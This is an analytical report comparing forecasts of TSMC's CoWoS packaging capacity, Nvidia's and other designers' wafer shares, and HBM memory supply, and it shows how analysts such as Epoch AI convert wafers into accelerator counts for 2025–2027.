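DIGITIMES's figure for Nvidia's bookings looks too high for TSMC's capacity. If TSMC's monthly capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers at the start of 2026 to 127,000 at the end, it will average 98,500, or about 1.18 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's reported bookings of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers would be 68–72% of that total. At its more usual share of 55–60%, Nvidia would get 650,000 to 710,000.

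Packaging outside TSMC probably explains most of the gap. Chan and colleagues expect Amkor and ASE to handle 165,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026. If DIGITIMES's figure includes a similar number, TSMC's part falls to 635,000–685,000 wafers, or 54–58% of its capacity. That range includes the 680,000 that Chan and colleagues assign to TSMC. (Their subtotals for Nvidia add up to 845,000, which is 30,000 short of their 875,000 total.) The DIGITIMES article's wording also suggests that its figure includes outside packaging. The article covers expansion at ASE, Amkor and UMC as well as TSMC, and its headline puts Nvidia's bookings at "over half", which would be an odd description of 70%. The bookings are 54–57% of the whole industry's 1.479 million wafers.

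The 165,000 figure dates from five months after the DIGITIMES article, which weakens this explanation. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to send only about 80,000 wafers to Amkor and ASE. Subtracting 80,000 instead would leave Nvidia with 61–65% of TSMC's capacity, still somewhat above the usual range.

Bookings for later years could account for some of the rest. The DIGITIMES headline refers to 2026–27, although Zuhair assigns the whole amount to 2026. The figure is unlikely to be a two-year total, since Morgan Stanley's later forecasts for Nvidia add up to nearly 2 million wafers over the two years. Nvidia may also have reserved more than it will use, as TrendForce said customers had done before March 2025. TSMC has also raised its plans since December. If it processes the 1.3 million wafers that investors expect for 2026, Nvidia's bookings would be 61–65% of that, even if TSMC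 processed all of Nvidia's wafers itself.

### Why shares are hard to compare

Some forecasters count bookings, some count demand, and others count the wafers customers use. In a shortage, bookings tend to be the highest figure and use the lowest, so a customer's estimated share may depend on which one the forecaster counts.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA* (Nomad76, February 2025) relayed an Economic Daily News report that Nvidia had secured over 70% of capacity for CoWoS-L, one variant of CoWoS. If CoWoS-L was about 55% of total CoWoS capacity, as DIGITIMES Research forecast, 70% of it is only about 38% of the total. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. But Chan and colleagues list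 Apple as a customer only for SoIC, TSMC's process for stacking chips on top of each other, and not for CoWoS.

Design partners cause the most confusion because analysts often list a chip's wafers under the partner's name. Google develops its accelerators, called TPUs, with Broadcom and MediaTek. Chan and colleagues give Broadcom 290,000 wafers in 2026, or 20% of demand, but they assign only 225,000 of these to TPUs. The other 65,000 presumably go to Broadcom's other custom chips and its network chips. MediaTek has another 40,000 for a third TPU, so Google's total is 265,000 wafers, or 18% of demand. Broadcom's figure is close to Google's total only because leaving out MediaTek's wafers partly offsets including the wafers for Broadcom's other chips.

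The cancellation is unreliable because cloud companies change partners. TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Boosts 2026 CoWoS Orders with Foundries on Strong ASIC Demand* (2025) relayed a Commercial Times report that Broadcom had increased its orders, and added TrendForce's own observation that Google had moved from one design partner to two. Meta worked with Broadcom on the second version of its MTIA accelerator, while GUC, a TSMC affiliate, was reportedly providing services for the third.

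AWS's wafers are even more scattered. Chan and colleagues write that AWS has booked 100,000 wafers for Trainium in 2026, but their customer table shows only 88,000, with 62,000 under Annapurna and 26,000 under Alchip. The 12,000-wafer difference equals the number of CoWoS-R wafers they list for Marvell. The bank does not state whether those are also for Trainium, but if they are, AWS's wafers appear in three rows of the table.

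Nvidia's row covers more than GPUs. Of the 875,000 wafers in the May forecast, 90,000 are for its Vera server processor and 60,000 are for its Spectrum network chips and a specialised chip called CPX. The main GPU lines take the other 725,000, or 49% of industry demand. Converting Nvidia's full 59% share into GPUs would overestimate their number by about a fifth.

### The shift towards AMD in 2027

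Nvidia's share of CoWoS demand may fall below half in 2027, even as it uses far more wafers. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports estimates that Nvidia's share will fall from 53.4% to 45.6% and AMD's will rise from 9% to about 20%. Digital Citizen does not name the forecaster, but the totals match the Morgan Stanley figures on Wallstreetcn. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also attributes the same shift to Morgan Stanley. Nvidia's demand would grow to 1.2 million wafers, out of about 2.7 million. The wafer counts on Wallstreetcn imply a steeper fall in Nvidia's share, from 56% to 45%.

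More than half of AMD's growth would come from Venice, a server processor rather than an AI accelerator. AMD's estimated total rises from 130,000 wafers to 530,000, and Venice's share of that rises from 50,000 to 270,000. Morgan Stanley attributes the demand to AI agents, which need more general-purpose computing alongside the accelerators.

TSMC may package few of those processors. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (November 2026) reported that TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority, so orders for server processors were moving to ASE, its sister company SPIL, and Amkor. Chan and colleagues had already expected ASE and SPIL to handle the 2026 Venice orders. If outside companies handle Venice in 2027 too, AMD would need about 260,000 wafers from TSMC, or roughly 13% of the 2 million that investors expect TSMC to process. The 20% figure would then overstate AMD's share of TSMC's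 capacity.

### A possible move to Intel's EMIB

Some cloud companies may move part of their production off CoWoS. In November 2025 TrendForce reported that Google planned to use Intel's EMIB for its TPU v9 in 2027, and that Meta was considering it for MTIA. It gave three reasons: Nvidia's GPUs already took most CoWoS capacity, the cloud companies' packages were getting larger, and US customers wanted more work done in the United States.

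EMIB places small silicon bridges directly in the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. TrendForce expected this to lower costs and improve yields. EMIB packages also warp less because they contain less silicon, which expands at a different rate from the surrounding materials when heated. But the bridges have limited room for wiring, which reduces bandwidth and slightly increases delays. TrendForce therefore expected EMIB to appeal mainly to ASIC customers, and Nvidia and AMD to stay with CoWoS for their high-bandwidth products.

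The package-size argument has weakened since then. TrendForce's 2025 comparison put CoWoS-L at about 3.5 reticles and an existing version of EMIB at 6. By August 2026, TSMC had 5.5-reticle packages in volume production, while Intel was aiming for more than 8 reticles that year with a newer version, EMIB-T. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company was preparing EMIB-T for customers' production increases in 2027, but TrendForce cautioned that nobody had fully validated its performance and reliability at scale.

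Limited CoWoS capacity remains a strong reason for customers to switch packaging suppliers. In April 2024 TrendForce predicted that suppliers such as Amkor and Intel would expand cautiously unless they won orders from outside Nvidia, such as for cloud companies' ASICs. Two years later it found that customers short of CoWoS were taking orders to SPIL and Amkor, and that Intel's EMIB was gaining ground. If Google moves TPU v9 to Intel, those chips will use no CoWoS wafers, so Google's share in the customer tables could fall and Nvidia's could rise, even in a year when Google builds more accelerators.

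## From packaging and memory supply to forecasts of accelerator output

TSMC can turn CoWoS wafers into accelerators only if memory makers supply enough HBM for the packages. The scarcer of the two limits output, so TrendForce forecasts both. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explained why both ran short at once. Nearly all HBM goes into CoWoS packages, and AI chips already used most of the supply of each, so there was no spare supply when demand surged in 2023. Processor dies were easier to get because TSMC's production lines for that generation of chips had been running below 70% of capacity. Nvidia also ordered its H100 wafers early and stored them until the packaging lines could take them.

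### TrendForce's HBM forecasts

TrendForce's free releases switch between demand, supply and shipments, so a change from one to the next isn't always a revision.

| Release | Forecast | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 290 million GB in 2023, up nearly 60%; growth of 30% or more in 2024 | Memory on accelerators |
| August 2023 | Up 105% in 2024 | Supply |
| March 2024 | Up about 260% in 2024 | Supply |
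| 6 May 2024 | Up nearly 200% in 2024; "expected to double in 2025" | Demand |
| 30 May 2024 | "will likely double by 2025" | Production |
| May 2025 | Over 30 billion gigabits in 2026 | Shipments |
| October 2025 | Up over 130% in 2025 and over 70% in 2026 | Demand |
| August 2026 | Up 50–60% in 2027 | Shipments |

The 290 million GB figure first referred to the memory on accelerators such as the H100. A week later, TrendForce's *AI and HPC Demand Set to Boost HBM Volume by Almost 60%* (2023) used it for global HBM demand and repeated the 30% growth forecast for 2024. The August figure of 105%, from TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%*, is for supply and comes from memory makers' production plans. But in the same release, TrendForce expected supply to go from 2.4% below demand to 0.6% above it. Together, these forecasts imply that TrendForce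 had in effect raised its forecast of demand growth in 2024 from 30% to about 99% in six weeks.

*Memory Makers on Track to Double HBM Output in 2023* (Shilov, 2023), published on the hardware site AnandTech, moved the 105% increase a year earlier, to 2023. Shilov contradicts this headline in the article, where he writes that production would rise substantially around the second quarter of 2024.

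By March 2024 TrendForce had raised its forecast of growth in HBM supply for 2024 from 105% to 260%, which gives 76% more memory from the same base. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, expected memory makers to devote about 250,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year, or 14% of all DRAM capacity. Wu put Samsung at around 130,000 wafers and SK hynix at around 120,000, which leaves nothing for Micron, so the total must be approximate. These are memory wafers and can't be compared directly with CoWoS wafers.

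HBM also takes a long time to make, more than two quarters from starting a wafer to finishing the packaged stack, according to Wu. Makers stack the memory dies and connect them with vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). In May 2024, TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* put the yield of that step at only 40–60% for HBM3e, then the newest generation.

The May release also has an ambiguous sentence about 2025, which literally means that the *growth rate* of demand would double, from nearly 200% to almost 400%. TrendForce almost certainly meant that demand itself would double, since it expected HBM to rise from 5% of DRAM output to over 10%. It also expected production to double.

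That autumn some in the market feared a glut. TrendForce's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024) called the 2025 outlook uncertain because makers were still learning to produce stacks of twelve dies reliably. TrendForce expected any surplus to affect mainly older types of HBM. It had predicted that demand would double, but by October 2025 its *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) put growth for the year even higher, at over 130%.

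The demand forecasts are fairly consistent. Starting from 290 million GB in 2023 and applying growth of 200%, 130% and 70% gives 3.4 billion GB in 2026. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) forecast 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion GB, which is about 10% higher. Both figures may now be too low, since TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) describes HBM forecasts as "revised upward repeatedly".

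### Converting wafers into accelerators

To estimate a company's accelerator output from CoWoS capacity, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

accelerators = wafers processed in the year × customer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

If TSMC's capacity grew steadily from 40,000 to 70,000 wafers a month during 2025, it averaged 55,000 a month, or 660,000 for the year. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve gives 840,000, which is 27% too high. With a 60% share of the 660,000, Nvidia would get 396,000 wafers.

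Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from the area of the processor dies and memory stacks, counting each stack as 11 mm by 11 mm. An H100 has one 814 mm² die and six stack positions, for a total of about 1,540 mm². A Blackwell B200 has twice the processor area and eight stacks, or about 2,600 mm². If its interposer is square, each side is about 51 mm. A four-by-four block of these squares measures 288 mm from corner to corner, which just fits on a 300 mm wafer with 3 mm unused at the edge, so a wafer holds about 16 Blackwell packages. The same method gives about 32 for the H100. Real interposers have gaps between the chips, so the true numbers may be somewhat lower.

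Epoch AI estimates a packaging yield of 95–99% for the older CoWoS-S and a somewhat lower yield for CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses. If both yielded 95%, Nvidia's 396,000 wafers would produce about 12 million H100s or 6 million B200s. The year-end mistake would add more than 1.6 million B200s that TSMC could not have packaged. An error of one package per wafer would change the B200 total by about 376,000. These totals also assume that Nvidia uses all its wafers for GPUs, although some go to its other chips.

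Larger packages also change how much memory each wafer needs. A wafer of H100s, with 80 GB each, takes about 2,560 GB of HBM. A wafer of B300s, the later Blackwell model with 288 GB each, takes about 4,600 GB, or 80% more. Demand for HBM could therefore rise sharply even if TSMC added no packaging capacity.

Memory per chip is hard to predict. In May 2024, TrendForce expected the B200 to have 288 GB, but Epoch AI lists it at 192 GB. Dividing the HBM supply by TrendForce's figure would have underestimated the number of B200s by a third.

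TrendForce's first HBM and CoWoS forecasts are roughly consistent with each other. At 80 GB per chip, 290 million GB of HBM would fill 3.6 million packages, which would need about 119,000 wafers, or 10,000 a month. TrendForce forecast a capacity of 12,000 a month by the end of 2023. For 2026, memory looks like the tighter limit. If TSMC filled 1.3 million wafers with B300s, they would need about 6 billion GB of HBM, and TrendForce forecasts 3.75 billion GB, about 63% of that. The real gap is smaller because some CoWoS packages have much less memory or none.

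### How Epoch AI estimates capacity use

Epoch AI runs the conversion in reverse. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, works out the wafers and memory those chips needed, and compares the results with estimates of total supply.

For CoWoS supply, it starts from year-end ranges:

| End of | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
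| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

It assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between these dates, which gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. It credits the 2025 range to the industry site SemiWiki and to TrendForce. The top of that range probably didn't come from TrendForce's analysts, though, because it matches the 75,000 that TrendForce's news service relayed from a newspaper. The 2026 range is well below more recent estimates, so anyone extending the model into 2026 should use a newer range.

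Epoch AI estimates the chip counts mainly by dividing company revenue by estimated prices. It then adds chips that companies had made but not yet sold. Nvidia, for example, held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of this to GPUs and uses estimated manufacturing costs to convert the dollars into chips. It assumes about 70% of the chips still in production had reached the packaging stage.

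It also adds chips that export controls left unsold. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of its H20, a GPU made for China, after the United States restricted sales in April 2025. Dividing the write-off by the estimated cost of an H20 gives 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports give. This is good evidence for the cost estimates, at least for this chip.

TSMC packages a chip before its designer sells it, so Epoch AI dates packaging eight weeks before the sale. It assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It then varies the uncertain inputs at random over many runs to get a range of results.

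Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM by value rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. This suggests that memory replaced packaging as the main limit on these companies' output during 2025.

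The low HBM share in 2024 doesn't mean supply was plentiful, because other buyers took about 36% in the last quarter, when Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. Other buyers' share fell to 15% in the next quarter. The 97% figure for the end of 2025 is uncertain because it depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory belongs in that quarter.

### Why Epoch AI has two totals for 2025

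Epoch AI has published two figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity in 2025, about 87% and over 90%. The 87% comes from the quarterly model, which uses AMD's balance sheet of 28 March 2026 and so dates from that spring or later. The figure of over 90% is undated and comes from a simpler annual model, which is probably the earlier version.

The annual model compares chips sold or added to inventory in 2025 with capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025. Because capacity was growing, it totaled only 580,000–625,000 wafers in that period, compared with about 645,000 in the calendar year. The quarterly model's 87% is about 560,000 wafers, which would be 93% of the smaller total. The choice of period could therefore explain the whole difference between the two models.

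The annual model also assumes that half of the unfinished chips had reached packaging, compared with 70% in the quarterly model. The higher share raises estimated CoWoS use, so it can't explain why the quarterly figure is lower.

### Using chip counts to test capacity estimates

Epoch AI's chip counts come from financial accounts rather than supply-chain surveys, so they can set a minimum for capacity. If the four designers used 560,000 wafers in 2025, the industry must have processed at least that many, or about 47,000 a month on average. TSMC's own minimum is slightly lower because outside companies packaged some of the chips. Morgan Stanley estimated that Amkor processed 35,000 wafers for Nvidia that year, which would reduce TSMC's minimum to about 44,000 a month.

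This test can rule out a very low capacity estimate, but it can't settle the usual disputes. The four designers used 91% of 2025's total capacity if monthly capacity reached 65,000 wafers by the end of the year, or 83% if it reached 75,000, and either share leaves room for other customers.

The four designers' estimated 99% share of CoWoS capacity in early 2025 is harder to believe, because it leaves only 1% for all the other companies that need CoWoS for network chips and accelerators. Epoch AI calls its estimate for that quarter fragile because the four designers' use exceeds total supply in many of its model runs. Either capacity was higher than Epoch AI assumed or the chip counts for that quarter are too high.

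Capacity modestly above Epoch AI's straight-line estimate would be enough. That estimate averages about 42,000 wafers a month for the quarter. If other customers took 13%, the share left over in Epoch AI's model for 2025 as a whole, capacity would have been about 47,000. TSMC may have expanded faster at the start of the year than a straight line implies.

When the chips were made could also explain part of the problem. The written-off H20s would have used about 21,000 wafers, or 9% of capacity in the two tightest quarters combined. Epoch AI assigns all of that packaging to those two quarters, based on its estimate of when Nvidia made the chips. If Nvidia made some of them earlier, both shares would fall. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000, but an annual total can't show whether the quarterly split is right.

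The later fall to 83–86% does not necessarily mean there was spare capacity, because customers outside the model may have used the rest. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L supply stayed tight. Any spare capacity was therefore probably in CoWoS-S, which could not be used for Blackwell.

### Forecasts of accelerator output

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia would increase H100 shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter. At 32 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, 400,000 a quarter requires about 4,400 CoWoS wafers a month, a little over a third of the 12,000 that TrendForce expected by the end of the year. Nvidia later sold chips of the same generation at a much higher rate. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 680,000 H200s and 350,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024.

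Forecasts based on demand could be much further off. In June 2023, TrendForce estimated how many GPUs the world's generative AI products would need in 2025. It assumed five products on the scale of ChatGPT, 25 medium-sized ones and 80 small ones, and arrived at a minimum of 145,600 to 233,700 Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100. Nvidia's H200 sales in that quarter of 2024 alone were about three times the top of the range. Because the estimate was a minimum, it wasn't strictly wrong, but it was a poor guide to how many accelerators customers would buy.

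TrendForce also forecast in May 2024 that Microsoft, Meta and AWS would together receive more than 30,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 by 2025. Each rack holds 36 or 72 GPUs, so 30,000 racks would hold 1.1 to 2.2 million GPUs and would require about 70,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers. That is 11–22% of the 660,000 wafers in the worked example, so packaging capacity alone would not have ruled out the forecast. Racks also need cooling, network equipment and assembly, which wafer counts don't measure.

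For 2027, TrendForce expects packaging to grow faster than memory. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, a newsletter report on TrendForce's November roadshow in Seoul, gives these forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-class packaging, wafers per month | 150,000 to 275,000 by end-2027 | 83% |
| Samsung and SK hynix HBM stacking, wafers per month | 380,000 to 540,000 by end-2027 | 42% |
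| AI chip shipments | Annual change in 2027 | 54% |

The packaging figures appear to cover the whole industry, so they can't be compared directly with estimates for TSMC alone. The forecast growth in chip shipments is much closer to that in memory. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) had forecast that HBM shipments would rise by 50–60%, still less than demand. If chip shipments rise by 54%, the average memory per chip would hardly change, although designers had been adding more with each generation.

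Designers can make more accelerators from the same memory supply by using shorter stacks. Nvidia planned stacks of twelve memory dies for its Rubin Ultra GPU, but in the third quarter of 2026 it began considering stacks of eight. With the same number of stacks per GPU, this would cut the memory dies in each GPU by a third, so a fixed supply could serve 50% more GPUs. TrendForce estimates that eight-die stacks will cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, because each still needs its own base die (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). Shorter stacks take up the same area on the interposer, so 50% more GPUs would need 50% more CoWoS wafers.
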